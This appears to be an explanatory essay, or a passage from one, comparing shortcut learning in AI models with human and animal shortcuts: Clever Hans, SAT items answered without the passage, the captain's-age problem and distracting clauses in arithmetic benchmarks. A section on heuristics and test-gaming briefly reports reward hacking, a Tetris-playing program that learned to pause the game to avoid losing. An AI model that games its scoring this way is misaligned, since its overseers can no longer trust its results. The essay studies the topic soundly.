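# Do humans learn shortcuts too? Human heuristics, machine shortcuts and the prediction of AI failures

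## What a shortcut is, and two readings of machine error

Shortcut learning is a common way for a trained AI system to go wrong. The system gets right answers from a cue that its designers did not intend it to use, and it fails when the cue is gone. In the standard example, a program is trained to recognise cows from photographs in which most of them stand on grass, and it comes to rely on the grass. It does well on farm pictures but misses a cow on a beach.

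The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran three photographs through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal".

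Three pictures are weak evidence, and the paper uses them only as an illustration. Its measured result concerns camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. The researchers trained a network on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, and it misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new images from those sites. At nine sites not used in training, in the same region and with much the same animals, the error was 41.04%. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the two figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at the new sites, so the network was probably relying on more than the scenery. Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site.

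The paper that coined the term, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), mentions the reverse case, in which a network can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Newer systems still take shortcuts like this, though it is hard to tell how often. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes models of the CLIP family, which match pictures to text, identifying a water ouzel (a small river bird) by the water around it. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated pictures that break ordinary expectations, such as a boat in a bathroom or a black banana, and scored each model on each picture by the worst of its six answers. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, scored 60% on these pictures and 86% on ordinary ones. People scored 96% on the odd pictures. The drop from 86% to 60% is partly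 due to the ordinary set being an easier test, since it included a question that models answered correctly about 95% of the time with the picture replaced by noise. Objects in the wrong place, like the cow, were among the easier violations, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, found that frontier models scored well on image benchmarks, including medical ones, with no image supplied, so they must have got many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

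### Why labelled examples leave the rule open

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers feed in a photograph, and the calculation produces a guess. A formula called the loss function measures how far the guess is from the label that a person attached to the photograph. A procedure called the optimiser then shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error on that photograph. This process repeats across the whole collection of photographs, usually many times.

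Nobody in this process explains what a cow is. Suppose every cow picture in the collection has grass in it and no other picture does. The rules "cow if there is a cow" and "cow if there is grass" then give the same labels and the same loss, so the corrections don't favour either one. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues with showing, in 2022, that it is widespread and that models that do equally well in training behave differently once they are in use.

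Whether relying on a background such as grass counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with the standard example of sorting waterbirds from landbirds. A lake in the background is an illegitimate cue if the task is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the lake is the evidence and the webbed feet are the distraction. The survey therefore defines *F*<sub>relevant</sub> as the input features that the task-setter accepts as evidence. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside *F*<sub>relevant</sub> is spurious, even a perfect one, and a model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

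Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend their time near water. Others come from how the data were sampled, as when one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them. Collecting more data may weaken the correlation between waterbirds and signatures, but not the one between waterbirds and water.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested groups and illustrate them with the toy problem of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the stars are bigger.

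The widest group contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller group within it fits the training pictures. Some of these rules work only on those pictures. For example, a table that stored each training picture with its label would label all of them correctly but could not label a new one, which is an extreme case of overfitting. A still smaller group also passes a test on new pictures produced in the same way as the training pictures. The innermost group is the intended solution, which keeps working when the pictures change in ways that should not matter. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the test on similar pictures but fail when the pictures change in these ways.

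At least three rules for telling stars from moons pass a test on pictures similar to the training data: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. The rules give the same answer on every picture in such a test, so distinguishing them takes an out-of-distribution test, whose inputs differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the stars and moons, then tested it on pictures where position no longer predicted category, and its accuracy fell to chance. Moving a star changes neither its shape nor its pixel count, so the drop shows that the network had learned location.

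However, a changed test exposes reliance only on the cue that it changes. If the researchers had varied the size of the objects but not their positions, they would have caught a model that counted pixels, but a model that relied on location would still have scored perfectly.

Most people would go by shape here. Location is easy for this network to use, even though the rule involves two diagonal pairs of corners, because each unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. A sum with positive weights in the star corners and negative weights in the moon corners gives the answer. Recognising a star anywhere in the picture takes a more complex computation. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would keep it from taking the location shortcut.

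These learners differ in their inductive bias, the built-in or acquired preferences that make a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. A network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together. For instance, the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. People also have inductive biases and need them. Edge's *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, a conversation about human learning, describes them as what lets people learn a new word or category from far too few examples to be certain of it.

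According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), recent work suggests that which cue a learner relies on depends jointly on how reliably the cue indicates the label and how easily the learner can extract it from the input. Ease of extraction varies between learners, and most of the disagreement about humans and machines concerns this variation. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) calls the mechanisms of shortcut learning poorly understood and reports that it is spread through the whole network, so there is no single layer to inspect.

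### Heuristics, biases and gaming the test

People confuse "shortcut" with other terms, including "heuristic". A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that ignores part of the information and is often right. A farmer who looks for her cows on the green parts of the hillside first is using a heuristic. It would become a shortcut only if she failed to recognise a cow standing on sand.

"Bias" is more ambiguous, because it can mean a skewed dataset, unfair decisions or, in "inductive bias", a preference that every learner needs. A skewed dataset makes a shortcut possible, but whether a model relies on that shortcut depends on the model.

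Test-gaming means raising one's score by exploiting features of the test while knowing what the test was meant to measure, as a student does by memorising last year's exam answers. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and learned to pause the game to avoid losing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the scoring formula. It looks like test-gaming, but it can be explained without assuming that the program knew what Tetris was for. The two can produce identical scores, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the learner knew.

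### The similarity view and the alien view

On the similarity view, machine shortcuts are of the same kind as human and animal ones. Any learner rewarded for right answers will tend to use whichever adequate cue is easiest for it, and will look more capable than it is until conditions change. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces, and rats in one laboratory seemed to see colours but were smelling the paint. Students pass exams by rote, which educational researchers call surface learning. Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, observe that algorithms have sometimes reproduced or amplified human biases, and they refer machine-learning researchers to the decades of work on bias in human learning and decision-making. The philosopher Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*,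 responds to critics who say that networks merely reward-hack and do not learn real solutions. He argues that these critics compare machines with people in a biased way. If the similarity view is right, good teachers and animal psychologists already have a procedure that can be used on machines, which is to look for the easy cue, remove it and test again.

The alien view holds that machine shortcuts rest on cues or processes foreign to people. For example, a network may use regularities in the pixels that no person would see. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) gives this as one reason why shortcuts are hard to diagnose, and adds that saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that mattered to a model, can fail basic checks. Written exams raise a similar concern. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that a test may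 measure the right thing in people and still mislead about AI, because it was designed for test-takers who lack a machine's capacity for memorising, approximate retrieval or exploiting shortcuts. On this view, relying on human experience can do harm, because people who see a right answer may assume the machine reached it as a person would and fail to check for a shortcut.

Both camps can cite the 2020 paper, in which Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a feature of learning systems in general, including brains. Three of them end *Shortcuts*, a version for general readers published in The Gradient, by likening networks to lazy humans. But the 2020 paper also reports that networks pick up high-frequency patterns, a kind of fine image detail, that are almost invisible to people. It partly attributes adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no change but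 the network's answer flips, to such patterns. Even in their use of backgrounds, people and networks are only loosely alike. People react faster to an object in its usual setting, but they are affected much less than networks when that setting is missing.

These findings are compatible. In both humans and networks, an easy cue can displace the intended one during learning, but the cues that are easy differ between them. Someone can fully accept the parallel and still be unable to predict what a particular network will do with a particular photograph.

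### Three questions

It helps to break the dispute into three questions that evidence can answer separately.

To show that people take shortcuts too, a researcher needs to find a person (or an animal, if the claim extends to animals) who passes a test by using an unintended cue and fails when the cue is removed.

People and machines might both take shortcuts, but different ones. Finding out whether their shortcuts match requires giving both the same material and comparing which cues they use or which items they get wrong.

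The answers to the other two questions don't determine whether people can foresee the machine's shortcuts. A dog handler can predict that a dog will follow a scent she cannot smell. Conversely, a model might use only cues that people also use, and an engineer could still fail to guess which of the thousands of cues in the training data it had learned.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding the associations a vision-language model has absorbed, on the premise that nobody knows all of them in advance. The tool has the model rank a set of pictures by how well they match a word, then checks what appears more often near the top than in the whole set. For one model, the word "good" brought up smiling faces, which plenty of people might have guessed. For the word "person", the same model favoured pictures of Asian women, whose share of the top results was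 about 19 percentage points higher than their share of the whole set, an association that seems hard to predict. Both associations are easy to understand once found, but the tool works from written captions, so it cannot find a cue that no caption would mention.

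## Animals and infants that solved a different task

The best-documented animal shortcut is Clever Hans's. Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him for four years much as he would have taught a child, using wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When a visitor asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine-tenths. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and pick out the wrong note in a chord. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans answered some strangers when von Osten was away, so an ordinary circus trick seemed unlikely.

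Pfungst, the psychologist who solved the case of the horse Clever Hans, kept careful counts of his trials. His book *Clever Hans* (1911, first published in German in 1907) reprints the findings of the commission that had examined the horse before him and failed to find the explanation.

### A commission looking for tricks

Thirteen men signed the commission's statement of 12 September 1904, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Their question was narrow: whether anyone was helping the horse, Hans, on purpose. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while the circus manager, who knew the most about tricks, watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. They ruled out deliberate signs and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this to mean that Hans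 could think.

The commission did try a few questions whose answers von Osten did not know. The explorer Carl Georg Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten was indoors, and von Osten then came out and asked for a calculation with it. In five such trials, Hans mostly tapped the starting number instead of the result, which the commission still found surprising. But other people in the yard may have been thinking of the number, and Pfungst later suggested that Hans had been reacting to one of them.

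### Removing the answer, then the view

Pfungst began his own trials that autumn, with Stumpf and a colleague who kept the records. His basic test was to ask Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness or bad temper could not explain the failures. He then fitted Hans with blinkers to find out whether the help was visual.

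| Task | Correct with the help available | Correct with the help removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 (questioner knew the number) | 8% of 49 (nobody knew it) |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 (questioner knew its place) | 0 of 12 (questioner did not) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 (questioner knew the sum) | 3 of 31 (nobody knew it) |
| Tapping a number in large blinkers | 89% of 56 (questioner in view) | 6% of 35 (questioner out of view) |

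When a card showed 8 and no person had seen it, Hans tapped 14. Once the questioner had looked at the card, Hans tapped 8. In some of the trials where Hans answered correctly although the questioner didn't know the answer, it turned out that someone else present did. For example, Hans got four of fourteen calendar dates right, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four.

The first trials with blinkers nearly led to the wrong conclusion. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinkers, and Hans, who strained to see the questioner, could sometimes look around them. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Anyone who counted these as trials in which he could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, would have concluded that he did not need to. The figures in the table come from later trials with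 blinkers 15 centimetres square, which left only 11 of 102 trials in doubt. An engineer who deletes a suspected cue from a model's test data can make the same mistake. If some of the cue remains, the model keeps its score and so seems not to rely on the cue.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him silently pronouncing the question, and he had tested this. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by covering the horse's ears, Hans failed in 95% of 20 trials. When he left a gap for the sound to get through, Hans was right in all 28. These results were clearer than most of Pfungst's, but they were not good evidence for his theory. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the sound blocked. He also found that he did not need to ask the question at all, even in his head. Von Osten knew which trials ought to fail, and his body presumably signaled this to the horse.

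### The movement

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to see the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. Pfungst had been doing it too, and noticed only after seeing it in von Osten.

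Two observers with stopwatches timed the man's head and the horse's hoof separately to check that the man moved first. The order was clear for Schillings and Pfungst but much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, and in two early series the horse was more often timed as moving first. Pfungst blamed the observers' lack of practice, since the later series came out as he expected, but the timings alone would leave some doubt.

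The better evidence is that Pfungst could control Hans's answers by giving the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four, did not move until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. All 26 of these trials went the same way. Leaning forward set Hans tapping even when no question had been asked, and leaning further made him tap faster. Hans hurried when the answer was a large number because von Osten bent lower when he expected a long count. Admirers had taken the hurrying as a sign of intelligence.

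Pfungst then played the horse's role himself in the laboratory. Twenty-five people, one at a time, stood at his right and concentrated on a number. He tapped with his hand until he thought he saw the signal to stop. All but two of them made the same involuntary movement, and none worked out what he was watching for. He also made the same mistakes as Hans, such as stopping one tap early or late. In another set of trials, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "down", "yes" and "no", usually from a set of four or six, and he named the word correctly in 73% of 350 attempts.

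Pfungst measured the movement by attaching levers to the heads of four people. The levers traced each rise and fall of the head on smoked paper at five times its actual size. In forty recordings, the jerk averaged 1 millimetre and ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 millimetres. Pfungst never measured von Osten this way. He estimated by comparison that von Osten's jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre, so that figure is a guess, though he had spent weeks watching von Osten's head.

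### How far the horse was like a machine

Nobody recorded how Hans learned the cue, but Pfungst offered a reconstruction. During the lessons the pins, the balls and the spoken words kept changing, and they meant nothing to the horse. The only constant was that his teacher, von Osten, straightened up at the right number, and Hans got a carrot if he stopped tapping then. He was rewarded for the right number of taps however he arrived at it, just as a loss function scores a network's answer regardless of how the network produced it. Pfungst added that as Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements became smaller, but Hans kept following them. If that is right, the cue may have been easy to see at first, and the training gradually made it too small for people to notice.

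The case therefore counts against the version of the alien view that says only machines pick up cues that everybody misses. Von Osten missed this cue for four years, although it was a movement of his own neck. The case also counts against the idea that people can never learn to see a cue they have overlooked, because Pfungst learned to read this one well enough to take the horse's place. Reading it took some skill, however. Stumpf reports that visitors who had been told which movements to look for regularly came back and said there was nothing to see.

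The record is mixed on whether people could have foreseen Clever Hans's shortcut. Many sceptics suspected signals from the start. They proposed the owner's hat, his long coat, his eyes and the hand that went into the carrot pocket, but the guesses Pfungst lists don't include the actual signal, a jerk of the head. Stumpf came closest. In September, before the decisive trials, he told a newspaper reporter that the horse might be responding to unintentional signs of an unknown kind. But he expected a faint whisper through the nose, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had missed. He had predicted the type of failure but not the sense involved, so a test based on his guess would have covered the horse's ears.

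Hans's errors were a better guide to how he solved his tasks than anyone's theory. Some resembled a child's: he was often out by one, and he did worse on large numbers. But he also had trouble with the number 1, even though he could apparently add fractions. Von Osten knew about this and thought little of it. The cue explains it, since a questioner who has only just tensed up cannot relax again after a single tap. When von Osten sent Hans to fetch a cloth of a particular colour from a row, 73% of his 63 mistakes were the cloth next to the right one, whatever its colour, because he was following the direction in which von Osten faced.

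### The photographer's tag and the painted maze

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019), whose title refers to the horse, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag printed on many of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Pfungst obtained the same kind of proof by staying bent over until Hans had tapped 20 times.

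The classifier's cue was easier for people to see than the one Clever Hans used. Anyone who can read could have seen the tag, whereas thirteen observers failed to see von Osten's head move. People overlooked the tag because they could recognise the horse in the picture without it. The researchers could also trace the classifier's calculation back to the parts of the picture that had contributed most to its answer, while Pfungst had to work from Hans's behaviour, testing one possible cue at a time.

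The story of the rats that smelled the paint is much weaker evidence than the case of Hans. As Geirhos and colleagues tell it, rats learned to find their way through a maze, seemingly by seeing fine differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually telling the paints apart by smell, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability vanished. The story is plausible and fits the pattern exactly, but its source is a personal communication, not a published experiment, so there are no trial counts to check.

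### Helpers, hinderers and a bounce

Psychologists who study infants face the same difficulty as von Osten's visitors, since their subjects cannot explain themselves either. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* outlines a dispute that has run since 2007, when Hamlin and colleagues showed infants, some only six months old, a puppet show with wooden shapes that had googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it up to the top, and in the other a square pushed it down to the bottom. The infants could then reach for either the triangle or the square, and they nearly always chose the triangle, which had helped. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. They had also run control experiments to check whether something simpler, such as a preference for upward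 movement, explained the choice.

In 2012 Scarf and colleagues pointed out that those controls had missed a difference between the scenes. The circle bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, but it did not bounce in the hinderer's scene. They restaged the show with the bounce at the top, at the bottom after the hindering, or in both places. Infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, their choices split evenly. Hamlin replied in 2015 with further experiments indicating that small differences in the restaged show might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to get anywhere, leaving them only the bounce to go on. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference for the helper.

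This dispute is a poor example of a shortcut in infants, though writers on AI sometimes use it as one. Nobody rewarded the infants for choosing the helper, so they had no test to pass. And if the large replication is right, infants may not prefer the helper at all, which would leave nothing to explain. If anyone made a mistake, it was the adults who interpreted the behaviour. The dispute still shows how hard such controls are to design. Hamlin and colleagues looked for simpler explanations and tested some, but they missed the bounce.

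### Morgan's Canon and the same strategy assumption

Students of animal behaviour have had a rule against this mistake since 1894, when the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called Morgan's Canon. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a similar rule for machine learning, that nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. The rule is meant to check what they call the "same strategy assumption", people's tendency to assume that a learner who reaches the same result as they would got there in the same way. For example, a person who taps nine and then ten for two-fifths plus a half has added the fractions, so people assume that the horse did too.

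The Canon is a sensible default, but it doesn't show where to look for a simpler explanation. Stumpf followed it and kept looking, but in September 1904 all the known simpler explanations had failed, and he was prepared to accept that the horse could think if a careful examination left nothing else. Applying the Canon to networks also requires deciding which ability is the lower one. Morgan ranked faculties by what was known of animal minds, but as the stars and moons example showed, what is easy for a network may not look simple to a person.

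Finding a shortcut also doesn't prove that the learner lacks the real ability. Stumpf thought it came close to proving this. He argued that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought in Hans, philosophers were right to deny it to animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals. Pfungst made a more careful and better argument. He noted that a horse kept in a dark stall for most of its life may not be a fair specimen, and that no one had yet suggested a suitable way to find conceptual thought in an animal. His account of the lessons gives another reason for caution. For four years Hans could earn every carrot by watching his teacher's head, so he never needed to learn to count. The same caution applies to a network trained on pictures with tags.

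Hans shows that living learners take shortcuts. He passed a test by using an unintended cue and failed when Pfungst removed it, and the counts can be checked. But one horse can't show how common this is. The famous cases are a badly skewed sample, because a horse that seems to do fractions gets far more attention than an animal that learned what its trainer meant to teach. They also can't show whether animals and machines would pick the same cue. Hans could watch a man while the classifier had only pictures, and no one has given animals and machines the same task.

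## Students who pass tests without the knowledge, and models that do the same

Exams offer better evidence than Clever Hans of how common shortcuts are among living learners, because thousands of students take them and Hans was a single horse. Exams also resemble benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare language models. In a few cases, education researchers and machine-learning researchers have run almost the same check, leaving out the part of the question that should matter most and counting how many answers are still right.

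### Reading questions without the passage

The SAT, an American college admissions test, includes multiple-choice questions about prose passages. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, ran two experiments with 197 college students in which they left out the passages. The students still scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the questions that candidates normally find hard were also harder for these students. The researchers concluded that the task depends substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

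In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students from eight secondary schools questions similar to those on the revised SAT introduced in 1994, but without the passages, and then asked how they had chosen their answers. Most often, the students had looked for answers consistent with the other questions in the set, or had worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers. These strategies also succeeded more often than the others. Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 students did better than chance but worse than 10,000 students who had taken the test with the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The gap may understate how much the passages help, because Powers and Wilson had picked able students.

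Psychologists use the term test-wiseness for skill at getting marks from the form of a test, for instance by picking the longest option. Working out what a passage says from its questions is partly test-wiseness, but it also takes some of the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed the studies that criticised the test and pointed out these clues between questions. The critics were not persuaded, and a later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, repeated the experiment on two forms of the revised test and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

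The correlation with verbal scores doesn't settle this argument, because good readers are probably better at guessing what a passage says as well as at reading it. A more basic limit of these experiments is that the students had no passage to read, so their scores prove that the questions give answers away, but not that candidates who have the passage ignore it.

The machine counterpart comes from natural language inference, in which a program has to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. To build SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of her sticks (false), and that she was selling them to help provide for her family (neither).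 Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses. It performed well even though it was never given a premise.

The crowd workers had been saving effort. It is easy to contradict a sentence by adding "not", or to write something that might or might not be true by adding a purpose. The classifier learned these habits, so its shortcut depended on one that people had taken when they wrote the sentences.

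Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the correct label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, trained on sentences from three language models as well as on SNLI. On SNLI's own test sentences, a word-counting classifier reportedly reached 64% accuracy and a small neural language model 72%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on human ones, so the models' writing may share patterns that human writing lacks.

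SNLI still contains words that give away the label, and new models can learn them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the words most strongly tied to contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Its remedy gives less weight in training to examples that a model can easily label from one sentence alone. Dropping the remedy lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. This is weak evidence about whether the remedy works, because SNLI's test sentences contain the same giveaways as its training sentences.

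Results from arithmetic match the SAT experiments still more closely. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models from about 2021 correctly answered 60–80% of the word problems in two older collections after researchers had deleted the question from each problem.

Both kinds of test give away some answers, but the students and the sentence classifier exploited this differently. The students had never seen the answers to these questions and worked from the meaning of the text that remained without the passage. The classifier had been trained on a great many labelled examples and used "nobody" as a cue without understanding the word. A person could use that cue too once somebody pointed it out. But a teacher who knew only how students answer questions without the passage would have looked for clues in the meaning,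 and probably wouldn't have thought to count the word "not".

### The captain's age and the smaller kiwis

Around 1980, a mathematics educator in Grenoble told 97 pupils, aged about seven to nine, that a boat was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?*, the educator's group reported that 76 of the pupils worked out an age from the two numbers. The group had believed that children check whether the numbers in a word problem are relevant to the question, and the educator had set the problem to make sure.

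The group then wrote six more problems like this and added a line asking pupils what they thought of the problem. Of 171 pupils in the same school years, 143 gave an age, and only 16 of those expressed any doubt. Among 118 pupils about two years older, 36 gave an age and 74 said the question had no answer.

The pupils seem less foolish from their remarks than from the totals. In one class of 28, nine pupils refused to work out a captain's age from the sheep on his boat, then decided that a teacher with seven rows of four tables in the classroom must be 28. One explained that the second problem was less silly. An older pupil, asked for a shepherd's age given 125 sheep and 5 dogs, divided because adding and subtracting gave 130 and 120, which seemed too old, while 25 seemed all right. A younger child calculated his own age as 20 from the pencils in his pocket. When an adult pointed out that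 he knew he wasn't 20, he said it was the adult's fault for giving him the wrong numbers.

That child knew the answer was false and thought he had done what the exercise required. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which pupils turn numbers and keywords into a calculation without picturing the situation. It works on most textbook problems, so the captain problem is an out-of-distribution test for it. Jiménez and Verschaffel tested children from grades 1 to 6 on four problems that broke the usual pattern, for example by having no solution or more than one. Only 37.9% of the responses were correct, and 18.3% on the unsolvable problem. *La construction de réponses à des problèmes impossibles* (1994) explains such answers partly by the "didactic contract", the unspoken understanding between teacher and pupil about what a question calls for. A pupil who has never met an unanswerable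 question in class has good reason to think that the captain problem has an answer.

Strohmaier and colleagues gave the captain problem and similar problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, five times each. On 39 classic problems that test sense-making in pupils, acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for GPT-5. The models mostly declined to give the captain's age. They did worse when the nonsense was harder to spot. For example, the reasoning model o3 calculated a worker's savings for a harvest season lasting 1,181 weeks. Across all the nonsensical problems, o3 simply calculated an answer in 29% of cases. A teacher who tested a model only on the captain problem would therefore have overestimated its ability to spot nonsense. The problem is also decades old and famous, so the models' training data may have included it, along with explanations of its point.

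The models did far better than students on ordinary problems. o3 solved all 20 questions taken from PISA, an international survey of school performance, while fifteen-year-olds had averaged 41% on the same questions. Strohmaier and colleagues had no student data of their own, but they think the models probably beat students on the tricky problems too.

In the best-known machine result, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. For several models, it stayed low even after the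 researchers showed them eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also reported that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. The paper does not cover the irrelevant clauses.

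A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), tests whether the distracting clauses were really irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their problems with such clauses, so the post's writer had Claude Opus 4.6 compose 945 new ones. GPT-4o and two Claude models from 2025 and 2026 lost accuracy on these much as in the original study. But on the 117 problems whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, the models lost at most two percentage points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. The post argues that the models had been making a sensible guess, since a problem that mentions that five kiwis are small might mean that they shouldn't be counted.

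The point about the kiwis is fair, but the filter is a weakness. A language model chose which clauses counted as irrelevant, so it may have kept the ones that are easy for language models to ignore. It would have been better to have people choose. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop disappeared with its selection too.

Other tests still find the problem. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 made mistakes on Bangla school problems with one to four added details. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues controlled exactly what was irrelevant by generating problems from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. Models still took wrong steps. But there is now little evidence that the strongest models of 2026 have a serious weakness on short English problems.

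The writer defends the models much as researchers have defended the pupils. Both defences hold that the solver assumes the numbers are in the question for a reason. This parallel is the best support for the similarity view in the arithmetic studies, but it rests on an interpretation. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that changed names would not confuse a pupil with real understanding, but they tested only models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 experiment in which interesting but irrelevant details made people worse at solving problems. It predicts that people would also stumble on its own test items, but leaves that comparison for later. Nobody can say whether the same distracting clauses mislead pupils and models until someone tests both groups on them.

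### Learning what the marker wants

In the experiments so far, the researchers had deliberately altered the test, but ordinary teaching can also reward the wrong thing. Marton and Säljö (1976), in *On Qualitative Differences in Learning*, had Swedish university students read a text and asked them what it said and how they had read it. Some had tried to remember the wording, in case of questions, and often could not say what the author was arguing. Others had looked for the argument. Marton and Säljö called these surface-level and deep-level processing. They also found that the questions students expected could change how they read, so surface learning is partly a product of the exam. A loss function has a similar influence on how a network learns.

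But the same student can read for the wording in one course and for the argument in another, so "surface learner" is a poor label for a person. This is one reason to be careful about applying it to a network.

Benny, a twelve-year-old pupil, went further wrong without anyone noticing. He was working alone through a course of booklets and tests, and his teacher thought he was doing well. Erlwanger (1973) interviewed him for *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the numerator and denominator and put in a decimal point, so he got 1.5 for 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4. Markers checked his answers against a key and could reject a correct answer written in a different form. Benny had therefore decided that mathematics was a collection of arbitrary rules and that his job was to find the answer in the key.

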